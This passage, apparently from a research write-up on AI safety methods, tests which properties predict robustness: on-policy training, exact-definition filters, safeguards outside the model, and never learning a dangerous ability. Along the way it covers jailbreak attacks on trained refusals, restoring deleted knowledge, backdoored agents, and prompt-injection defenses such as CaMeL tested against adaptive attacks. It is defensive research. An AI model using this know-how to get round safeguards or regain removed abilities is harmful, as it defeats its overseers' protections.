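Four other properties seem to fit the results better than simplicity does. All four came to mind only after the results were known, so a good fit is weak evidence. The table applies each property to the rows where it predicts a result.

| Prediction | Right | Wrong | No winner | Chance of doing at least this well by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
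| The method trained on on-policy data wins | 4 | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| A simple filter wins if the forbidden output has an exact definition, and otherwise loses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| A safeguard outside the model beats one that relies on the model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31% |
| A model that never learned the dangerous ability beats one trained to suppress it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

*The last column leaves out rows with no winner.*

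None of these results would be surprising if it arose by chance, and trying more predictors makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. A property assigned to the methods by coin toss would get at least four of the five rows right 19% of the time. With ten such properties, the chance that at least one would do this well is 87%.

In the rows that compare DPO with PPO and SFT with reinforcement learning, the on-policy method is always the more elaborate one, so the table can't show whether PPO won because it learned from its own responses or because of something else in its design. On-policy data can't be the whole explanation, because iterative DPO also uses it and still fell short of PPO on helpfulness and code.

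The exact-definition rule predicted all three results correctly, but two of those predictions were nearly true by construction. An exact definition is also not enough to make a method robust, since the models trained never to write "purple" failed under attack. The definition helped only when ordinary code applied it to the finished response.

Only one row can test whether robustness depends on the model never having learned the dangerous ability, because in almost every other comparison both models had learned it. Token filtering did better than document filtering, which also supports this predictor, since the stricter filter left less to recover. A more serious limit is that an attacker with suitable data can easily restore the deleted knowledge.

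Apart from the scores, one reason to expect safeguards outside the model to hold up better is that a prompt that takes over the model doesn't automatically take over a separate program. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies this to AI agents, which can use software tools. Even a model with a hidden backdoor can't send a secret over a network connection that the surrounding system doesn't provide. CaMeL, a design based on this idea, keeps untrusted data from deciding which actions the agent takes. It completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents, with its claimed security property in place.

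But being outside the model is not enough, since the perplexity filter is also outside and did badly. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, the models' own safety training mattered more than any outside defense against single prompts. The one miss in the table is best-of-n, which did slightly worse than PPO with the same reward model. An outside safeguard that relies on a learned score can introduce errors of its own.

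The strongest version of this prediction is about fixed rules that limit what an agent may do, whatever the model writes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) proposes testing it on CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, using 97 tasks and 629 attack cases from AgentDojo. The attacker would know the rules and optimize against them, and the test would also measure how much ordinary work the agent still completes. The paper treats as open whether the rules would hold under such a strong attack or fail as the earlier defenses did.
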